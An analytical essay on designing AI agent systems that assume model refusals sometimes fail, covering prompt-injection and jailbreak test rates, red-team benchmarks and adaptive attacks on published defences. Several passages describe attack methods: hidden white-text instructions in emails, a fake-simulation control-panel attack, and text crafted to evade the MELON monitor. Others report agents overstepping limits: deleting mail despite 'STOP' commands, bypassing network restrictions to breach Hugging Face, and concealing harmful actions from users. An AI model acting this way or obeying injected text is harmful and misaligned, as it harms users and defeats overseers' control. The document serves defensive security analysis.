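# Designing AI systems on the assumption that the model's refusals will sometimes fail

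## Refusals, the attacks that defeat them, and the systems around the model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and turn some instructions down. A *refusal* is a trained behaviour in which the model declines a harmful request or ignores an instruction that an outsider has planted in the material it reads. For example, the model replies that it cannot help when a user asks for working malware. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the model summarises the email without forwarding anything.

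A model's refusals usually work but sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, a post about the security of the company's Claude models, acknowledges that no browser agent is immune to planted instructions and treats even a 1% success rate for attackers as a meaningful risk. A company that deploys such a model therefore has to decide what the rest of its system should do when the model fails to refuse.

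### How training produces a refusal

In the older way of training refusals, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model on these examples until it is likely to refuse similar requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the result as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model either complies in full or answers with a stock apology. This can work well for obviously harmful prompts but works poorly for questions that have both innocent and dangerous uses. OpenAI's example is a request for the firing current, battery type and circuit resistance needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge. Its o3 model, trained in the older way, treated the request as innocent and supplied the numbers.

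For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training signal on the reply instead of the request. Training penalises replies that break the company's safety policies, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the rest according to how helpful they are. An informative refusal can therefore score well. GPT-5 declined to give the firing numbers, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the vendor. To counter planted instructions, Anthropic also uses rewards. It places hostile text in simulated web pages and rewards the model for identifying the text and not complying with it.

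All of these methods change how likely a refusal is without installing a rule. Banking software rejects a withdrawal larger than the balance because a programmer wrote a comparison that runs every time, and another programmer can read and check it. A language model contains no such rule. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks a token, and repeats. Those probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including anything an attacker wrote.

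The side effects of refusal training support this. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the refusal of harmless requests to verbal cues. Models trained to refuse come to associate refusal with wording that occurs in harmful requests, even when the wording itself is innocent. In the training runs behind *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training on one fixed refusal with training on one fixed but irrelevant sentence. The fixed refusal behaves much like the irrelevant sentence, in that the model learns to produce it with little connection to the prompt's content. If that is right, later training could overwrite the habit about as easily as earlier training created it.

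Other training methods may do better, though the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested three such methods on three open models, all small by current standards. They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few fragile internal components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected by developers with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three goals, and they caution against treating any of them as a reliable defence in security-critical work.

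OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) says that the model should follow users and developers except where a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why its models do not yet fully behave this way. Training can lag behind revisions of the document or accidentally teach the wrong thing. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere. And no training process covers every situation that comes up in real use. This last problem is probably the hardest to deal with, because an attacker can look for the situations that training missed.

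### Agents, tools and permissions

A wrong answer in a chat window does little until a person acts on it. An *agent* is a model that can act without that step by using tools, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests. A *tool* is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as one that sends an email. A *permission* is a setting that determines what the agent may reach or do with its tools. For example, an assistant's account might be allowed to open the folder of supplier contracts but not the payroll.

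The model in an agent still only writes text. To send a message, for example, it writes a request in an agreed format that names the tool, the recipient and the contents. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Strangers can use it to put text in front of the model, since a tool result may be a web page or an email that anyone could have written. Engineers can also use it to block actions, because every request passes through a program they control.

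### Who attacks, who is harmed and who can prevent it

In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model does what it should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives examples of what such users want from a coding agent: malware, code for flooding a website with traffic, and software for monitoring people without their consent. The people harmed are mostly outside the conversation and often can't be identified beforehand. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on a different attack, notes that the victim is unclear in many jailbreaks. Because the user doesn't want to prevent the harm and the victim has no chance to, prevention falls to the company that trains and serves the model. It can improve the training, inspect requests and replies, and restrict who may use the most dangerous abilities.

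In *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in content that the agent reads on the user's behalf. Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to go through recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, which looks like a vendor's enquiry, contains white text, invisible to the user, that tells the agent to first forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the injection becomes a *hijack*. This harms the user, the user's employer and anyone discussed in the forwarded emails. The attacker need not choose the victims, since the same text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

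Researchers draw the line between jailbreaks and injections in different places. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, which is text that overrides an application's or user's instructions. The categories overlap, but someone who gets a translation tool to write computer code has overridden its instructions without asking for anything harmful. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates "direct" injection, where the attacker types the overriding text, from "indirect" injection, where the text is in material that the agent retrieves. The attacker's identity matters more to a designer than the mechanism, because it determines who is left to defend the system. The term "prompt injection" on its own is most useful for the indirect kind, in which an outsider works against the user.

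Users can do little about white text they cannot see. Developers can make hijacks rarer through training, but David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that they can ever eliminate them. SQL injection, an old website flaw, let text that a visitor typed into a form run as a database command. Programmers fixed it by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database engine never interprets as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data reach them as one stream of tokens. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can induce to misuse privileges the outsider lacks. On this view, whoever builds and deploys the agent has the strongest means of prevention, since they choose which tools it has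 while it reads strangers' text.

A model can also break a rule when no one is attacking it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced her account on his weblog. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent started deleting emails and continued after she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

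Yue was harmed even though she had given the instruction that should have prevented it. Ahmed asks whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation is responsible in such cases, but does not answer. It is easier to say how the harm could have been prevented than who was to blame. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete mail, the inbox would have stayed intact whatever happened to the instruction. Whoever set up the agent's access could have withheld that permission, and when someone runs OpenClaw privately, that may well be the user.

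An agent can also harm people who never dealt with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when the company had switched off some of the model's protections. Agents used a shared software service to get around network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were pursuing their evaluation tasks, and no outside attacker directed them.

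Most failures of this kind are less dramatic. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization drift" for violations that arise as an agent pursues its task, such as opening data that the task did not call for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get round security restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and these were also made in order to complete the user's task. The two figures measure very different things, so comparing them reveals little.

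### Safeguards, and a mail assistant

A *safeguard* is a protection outside the model's own training. For example, a payment program can reject any transfer to an account that isn't on the approved supplier list, whether the request came from a jailbreak, a hijack or a mistake. Many safeguards are *classifiers*, programs that sort their inputs into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. Some Anthropic products use one such check to inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and another to block tool calls that look dangerous.

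Like the model it protects, a classifier that has learned from examples will sometimes be wrong. The supplier list gives the same answer to the same request every time, though somebody has to keep it accurate. David C recommends relying mainly on predictable safeguards like this, which limit what the system can do, and warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

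A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle its correspondence. The agent reads 2,000 messages a day from outside the company, and it can search the company's files, send mail and pay invoices. Anyone who knows the company's address can put text in front of the model by sending a message. The example is plausible because OpenClaw's website already advertises that it clears inboxes and sends emails.

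### Dependable systems from parts that fail

Engineers have long built machines on the assumption that some parts will fail. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) explains how the mathematician John von Neumann treated the problem. He asked whether a designer could build a machine of any size from components that each give the wrong output with some small probability, and still keep the probability of a wrong result under control. The designer could run the calculation several times and take a majority vote, but the device that counts the votes would also be made of unreliable components. Shannon likened this to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

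Von Neumann found two ways to build a reliable network from unreliable components. The first replaces each part of the network with three copies and some comparing devices. It needs an enormous number of components, and it cannot reduce the error below a limit set by the components' reliability. The second carries each signal on a bundle of lines and reads it as 1 when nearly all the lines carry a 1, and as 0 when very few do. With voting components that err once in 200 operations, a 60,000-fold redundancy reduces the error to about one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

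Those numbers do not transfer to language models. Von Neumann's components fail by chance, whereas an attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail, and the same email might work against all 60,000 copies of one model. Designers can still use his approach of taking the component's failure rate as given and asking what arrangement around it would make the whole dependable. Computer security has a similar tradition, in which an operating system confines each program without relying on the program to behave correctly.

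If a model sometimes fails, by whatever route, and is likely to keep doing so, the rest of the system must account for those failures. For some uses, there may be no adequate way to do this. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

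## What a failure rate counts

A claim that attackers succeed 1% of the time is incomplete without its denominator. The company whose agent reads 2,000 outside messages a day might receive one malicious email from an attacker or fifty, and those emails might target its invoice payments, file search or outgoing mail. A tester can count failures per email, per persistent attacker or per kind of task. On the same results, these rates can differ by a factor of fifty or more.

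### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

People who test agents against prompt injection work with *scenarios*. A scenario fixes the user's task, the agent's tools, where the attacker's text appears, and the harmful action the attacker wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

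The *attempt-level rate* is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The *scenario-level rate* is the share of all scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The *chance of success within k attempts* is the probability that an attacker who tries k times in one scenario succeeds at least once.

Suppose testers make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 40 of the 8,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 0.5%. The scenario-level rate is 100% if each success came in a different scenario, and 2.5% if all 40 came in the same one.

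The right figure depends on the decision. The attempt-level rate gives the number of hijacks to expect. If the mail assistant receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and obeys 0.5% of them, that number is five, however unevenly they are spread. The chance of at least one hijack within k attempts matters more when a single hijack does all the damage, for example by emptying the company's account. The scenario-level rate is most useful to an engineer looking for weak points. It can only rise as testers make more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts.

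### From one attempt to many

A simple formula links the attempt-level rate to the chance of success within k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case, so the chance of success within k attempts is

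1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

With p at 0.5%, this gives about a 5% chance of at least one failure in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 63% in 200. When k times p is small, the result is close to k times p.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so one failure does not change the probability that the next attempt fails, and that they are equally hard, with the same p in every scenario. If both assumptions hold, the formula also predicts the scenario-level rate, because each scenario is then another run of k attempts.

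Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both rates for the same tests, which makes a check possible. The attacker in two of the tests was Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that uses search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its attacks. It made 200 attempts in each scenario. For the coding test, Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. For the computer-use test, where the agent operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking, Shade trained directly on the 14 test cases. A third test used attacks by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) on a web browser agent, with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios.

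The table compares the formula with the results when Anthropic's additional safeguards were off. All these runs used thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting.

| Model and test | Attempt-level rate | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
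| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 200 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The formula predicts that about 67% of the coding scenarios and 66% of the computer-use scenarios would break for Opus 5, but the observed shares are 33% and 7%. Chance can't explain the gap in computer use. An attempt-level rate of 0.54% means about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If 15 successes fell at random among 14 scenarios, the probability that they would all land in one is less than one in 10<sup>16</sup>.

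Earlier models deviate from the formula in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. The formula gives 38% for 10 attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports a computer-use test of Opus 4.6 in which the rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% within 200, while the formula gives almost 100%.

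### Why the formula overshoots

The formula's prediction is too high in all of these cases because the scenarios vary in difficulty. For example, if 1% of attempts succeed in one scenario and none ever do in another, the average rate is 0.5%, and the formula predicts a 63% chance of success within 200 attempts. The real chance is 87% in the first scenario and zero in the second, or 43% on average. Extra attempts add nothing in the first scenario once one has succeeded, and they never succeed in the second.

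The same holds for any mix of scenarios. The curve 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> flattens as p grows, so its average across scenarios is never above its value at the average p. If attempts within each scenario are independent, the formula at the average p gives an upper limit on the share of scenarios that break. The true share falls further below that limit as p varies more between scenarios.

Failures concentrated in a few situations are mostly good news for a designer, who can look for those situations and remove them. For example, if nearly all successful attacks on the mail assistant arrive in invoice attachments and end in a payment, the company could stop the agent from making payments while it reads attachments, with little loss of usefulness elsewhere.

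The average understates the risk to a company that leaves the weak scenario in place. In the one computer-use scenario where attacks worked, about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5%. An attacker who targeted only that scenario would succeed 7.5% of the time instead of 0.54%, and would have a roughly 69% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. The calculation of expected hijacks has the same weakness, because it assumes that real attacks are spread across scenarios as evenly as the test attacks were.

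Differences between scenarios may not be the whole explanation. Attack texts differ too, and an attacker who finds one that works will use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, since a model's output varies from run to run. But at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. On Opus 4.5, for instance, only about 0.5% of all original attempts had succeeded, so a proven attack is much more likely to succeed than an average attempt. A cluster of successes in one scenario could mean that the scenario is weak, or that the attacker happened to find a good text there and kept sending variations of it.

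### A different attacker finds different weak points

Later results from Anthropic make clustering less reassuring for designers. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. With the additional protection against injections off, the new attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and broke all 40 coding scenarios. The 27 scenarios that had held in July evidently did so only because the earlier attacker had failed to find attacks that worked in them.

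Part of the jump occurred because the September tests included Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, which can hand a request that looks related to hacking to the older Opus 4.8. Even the earlier attacker now succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts on Opus 5 and broke 27 of 40 scenarios, but Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison of the two attackers, because none of its requests went to another model in the test with the earlier one. That attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and broke 7 scenarios, while the stronger one succeeded in 19.47% and broke 36.

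Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test, more permissive than the threats it expects in practice. That may be right, but the comparison still shows that a failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. A designer should fix the situations where the model fails first, without assuming that it is safe in the rest.

The rate also depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that its July runs of the newest Claude models, labelled "without thinking", had thinking turned on. The computer-use rate for Opus 5 in those runs was 0.39%. With the setting corrected, the September rate without thinking was 3.57%, compared with 0.18% with thinking.

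The formula does fit one of the September tests. Two of 2,800 computer-use attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different scenario, and the formula predicts about two broken scenarios. This is weak evidence for independence. Two successes scattered at random among 14 scenarios would land in different ones 93% of the time, but they would often do so even if some scenarios were moderately easier to break than others.

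### The public competition

Large public contests are another source of failure rates. Participants bring ideas that a single company's testers might not have. NIST, the US standards agency, sees such contests as a distinctive way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Its AI centre worked with Gray Swan on one of them.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. Each attacker could see the conversation up to the point of injection and knew which harmful action to provoke, but had to succeed within a single turn of the agent's work. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

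The successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging. The second rate is higher because participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising.

By model, the attempt-level rate ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenario-level rates were much higher. Of the 37 scenarios that the organisers used in their final figures, Opus 4.5 broke in 13, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro broke in all 37. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier contest with a similar contrast. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models and achieved just over 60,000 policy violations, a rate of about 3%. Yet a benchmark that the contest's organisers built from the collected attacks reached success rates near 100% across all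 the agents and policies they tested.

The definition of a successful attack matters as much as the denominator. In most of the newer contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed the action in only about 24% of cases, so its 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argues that concealment is what allows real damage at scale, which is true for some harms. But a company whose agent has paid a false invoice has lost the money even if the agent mentions the payment, so it should care about the 2% as well.

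Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace through the contest. Participants could reuse attacks that had worked, so new scenarios weren't necessarily being broken at the same pace. In the most widely applicable attack, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. With minimal changes, this attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Scenarios that look unrelated can therefore share a weakness, so an attacker who succeeds in one may soon succeed in many others.

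### The benchmark built from the contests

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a fixed test, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The version in the Opus 5 system card used 28 new scenarios. Anthropic reports a selection of 1,130 attacks that participants had found against various models and that transferred well from one model to another. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

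Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among models from other companies, Muse Spark had the lowest failure rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, so one attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. From 3.1%, the formula gives 38% within 15 attempts, almost twice the reported figure, which again suggests that the failures cluster.

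In September, Gray Swan's expanded benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. These were the results for three Claude models, without protections specific to prompt injection but with the blocking classifiers on:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

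The most resistant model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The scenarios, the attacks and the treatment of flagged requests all changed between the two versions of the test, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model became easier to attack. Each version is still useful for comparing the models tested on it.

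Fable 5.1's figures come from five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. The formula gives 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15, matching the reported figures. With so few successes, the formula is almost the same as multiplying the rate by the number of attempts, and clustering would barely show. The rate still varied by kind of work, and within 15 attempts it was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A company that wants an agent to click through websites should use the computer-use rate instead of the average.

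Both versions use a fixed list of attacks developed against other models, so neither measures what an attacker could achieve by working on the model directly. Anthropic notes that models which took part in a contest usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored attacks to them. In September it stopped reporting results for such models. The list also raises the rates because it contains only attacks that worked somewhere. When Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest against all the models, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the contest itself, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

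### When a test finds no failures

Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards switched on. A true failure rate above zero could easily produce this result. If 1% of such scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would include no breakable ones about 27% of the time.

The usual way to express what such a result rules out is a 95% upper bound. Let q be the true share of scenarios that would break under the test. The chance of seeing no breaks in n independently chosen scenarios is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

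q = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/n.

For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. Any higher share would have produced at least one break more than 95% of the time.

Anthropic made 10 attempts per scenario, 1,290 in all. Putting 1,290 into the same formula gives a bound of about 0.23% on the attempt-level rate, but only if the attempts are independent, which they almost certainly are not. Ten attempts in one scenario share the same task, tools and web page, so whatever stops the first is likely to stop the others. The browser results without safeguards support this. Attempts succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, but in those 11 roughly four in ten succeeded. If the ten attempts always succeeded or failed together, the test would have only 129 separate observations, and the bound on the attempt-level rate would also be 2.3%. The right bound lies somewhere between 0.23% and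 2.3%.

Even the 2.3% bound is valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter. Anthropic's staff selected these environments, partly to ensure that the model always saw the attack. The bound accounts for bad luck in sampling, but not for a better attacker or a kind of website that nobody thought to include.

A failure rate also depends on how the cases were selected. In September's coding test with the earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests, and no attack among them succeeded. With the stronger attacker, it answered 2,826, again without a failure. If the requests are treated as independent samples, the upper bounds on the failure rate are about 0.8% and 0.1%. But Fable 5.1 received only the requests that the classifier had not sent to Opus 4.8. If attacks that look like hacking are also the most effective, the classifier had already removed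 the hardest cases. The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would handle the requests it never received.

### Refusals of malicious users

Tests of whether a model refuses a malicious user produce a different kind of rate. In one of Anthropic's tests, a coding agent receives 61 requests that break the company's rules, ten times each. According to the July system card, Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the time and failed to refuse the other 11%. In a separate set of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, it refused 93.75%. Both tests ran without additional safeguards.

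The 11% failure rate for refusals is about twenty times the 0.56% rate for injections in coding, but the two rates measure different things. The injection rate is the share of attacks that succeed when they come from a program trained to produce them. The refusal rate comes from repeating a fixed list of requests without rewording any that the model declines, so it measures how often a malicious user gets help just by asking. A determined jailbreaker would presumably succeed more often.

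The right response to a security request is also harder to determine. An agent that reads an email telling it to forward the whole mailbox should never obey, whatever the user's job, but a request to scan a network for weaknesses may come from an attacker or from the network's owner. Anthropic therefore tests models on a second list of 61 legitimate or ambiguous security requests, of which Opus 5 completed 99.82%. A developer could raise the refusal rate by training the model to be more suspicious, but the model would then probably refuse more of the requests on this second list.

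The 11% figure also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across requests. If the model had an 11% chance of complying with each request every time, a user who tried any one of them ten times would have about a 69% chance of getting help at least once. If it always complied with about seven of the 61 requests and never with the others, repeating a request would make no difference. The attempt-level rate is the same in both cases. Limiting repeated tries would help a great deal in the first case, but in the second the developer would need to find and fix the seven requests.

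Small changes to such a test can move the result by several points. When Anthropic ran an updated version in September, the refusal rate for coding requests was 83.6% for Opus 5 and 90.3% for Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Opus 5 had the higher rate in computer use, still at 93.75%, compared with 85.71% for Mythos 5.1.

A model can also get better at resisting injections while getting worse at refusing malicious users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but had the lowest refusal rate of the models compared in tests of malicious requests to agents. On these results, a company whose agent reads strangers' email for trusted staff might reasonably prefer Opus 5.5, while one that offers a coding agent to anonymous customers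 would have reason to hesitate.

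## Whether a rate measured in tests holds in use

A manufacturer that tests 10,000 relays and finds 20 faulty can expect about 0.2% of the next batch to be faulty. The prediction works because relays in the next batch fail for the same reasons as the tested ones, and nobody is arranging the conditions to make them fail. If a test finds that a mail assistant obeys 0.2% of malicious emails, the company using it can't assume that rate will hold in use, because attackers choose the emails.

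A model is partly like the relay, because it obeys any given malicious email with a fairly stable probability. The attempt-level rate in a test is the average of that probability over the emails the testers sent, whereas the rate in use is the average over the emails real attackers send. Suppose a model always obeys one attack text in 500 and never obeys the others. Testers who pick texts at random will measure a rate of 0.2%, but an attacker who has found the right text will succeed every time.

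This suggests that adversarial failures have no stable frequency, and that a measured rate depends on the testers as much as on the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. In computer security, a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers, who know how it works and have plenty of computing power, can't reliably beat it. A test can show that a defence is broken, but it can't show that one is robust, because no experiment can try every attack.

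A rate can still be useful if the tester states the attacker and the budget. "This attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios with 200 tries in each" gives others a result to compare with, and it may rank designs correctly even if a better attacker would break all 40. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. In its tests, four Gemini models attacked seven models. The strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, lowered every defender's score, but the order hardly changed. Gemini 4 Argon was always the hardest to hijack, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash came next, and the other four were far behind.

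Model rankings are less consistent across kinds of work. In Anthropic's July tests without additional safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, where 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Mythos 5 did far worse in the browser, where the rates were 29.7% and 3.70%.

A measured rate might also be an upper limit for attackers weaker than the one tested, but it is hard to tell which attackers are weaker. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated attacker with human contestants on the same 29 scenarios. The program broke 69% of them within 800 queries, while the contestants together broke all of them. A person with less computing power but a different approach could therefore still break a system that withstood the program.

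### "The attacker moves second"

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against *adaptive attackers*, who change the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Most of the defences' designers had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually measured on a fixed list of known attacks.

The main automated attack was a search. A language model proposed new attack texts, the defended agent processed them, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model then saw a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and tried to improve on them, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The 80 scenarios came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. These are the results for seven defences around Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo:

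| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 22 |
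| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a published attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat two more training-based defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised safety prompt. Data Sentinel checks whether text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacker bypassed it every time.

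The defence MELON records an agent's tool calls, then runs the model again with an instruction only to summarise the material. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they probably came from the material itself, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew this adapted by writing text that asked for the harmful action during the user's task but told any system making a summary to ignore the request. On Llama 3.3 70B, this knowledge raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

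The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks, because the fixed attacks used a single template while the adaptive ones could use up to 800 queries. Even so, the median successful search against these defences needed between 14 and 46 queries, and an attacker could easily send that many emails. Some of the defences also made each attempt harder without stopping a persistent attacker. In one scenario of the human contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

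Nasr and colleagues left out designs that set the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because their attacks were bound to fail against such designs in most of the chosen scenarios. Their result therefore applies to defences that rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack.

### What later tests found

Later work mostly supports that distinction. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary application code to check replies before delivery. But the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled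 Task Alignment* (2026), which tested several defences of a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that most evidence for defences outside the model also comes from fixed attacks. They tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past Progent did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%. This is weak evidence that Progent withstands such attacks, since they used one hand-written template against a small model.

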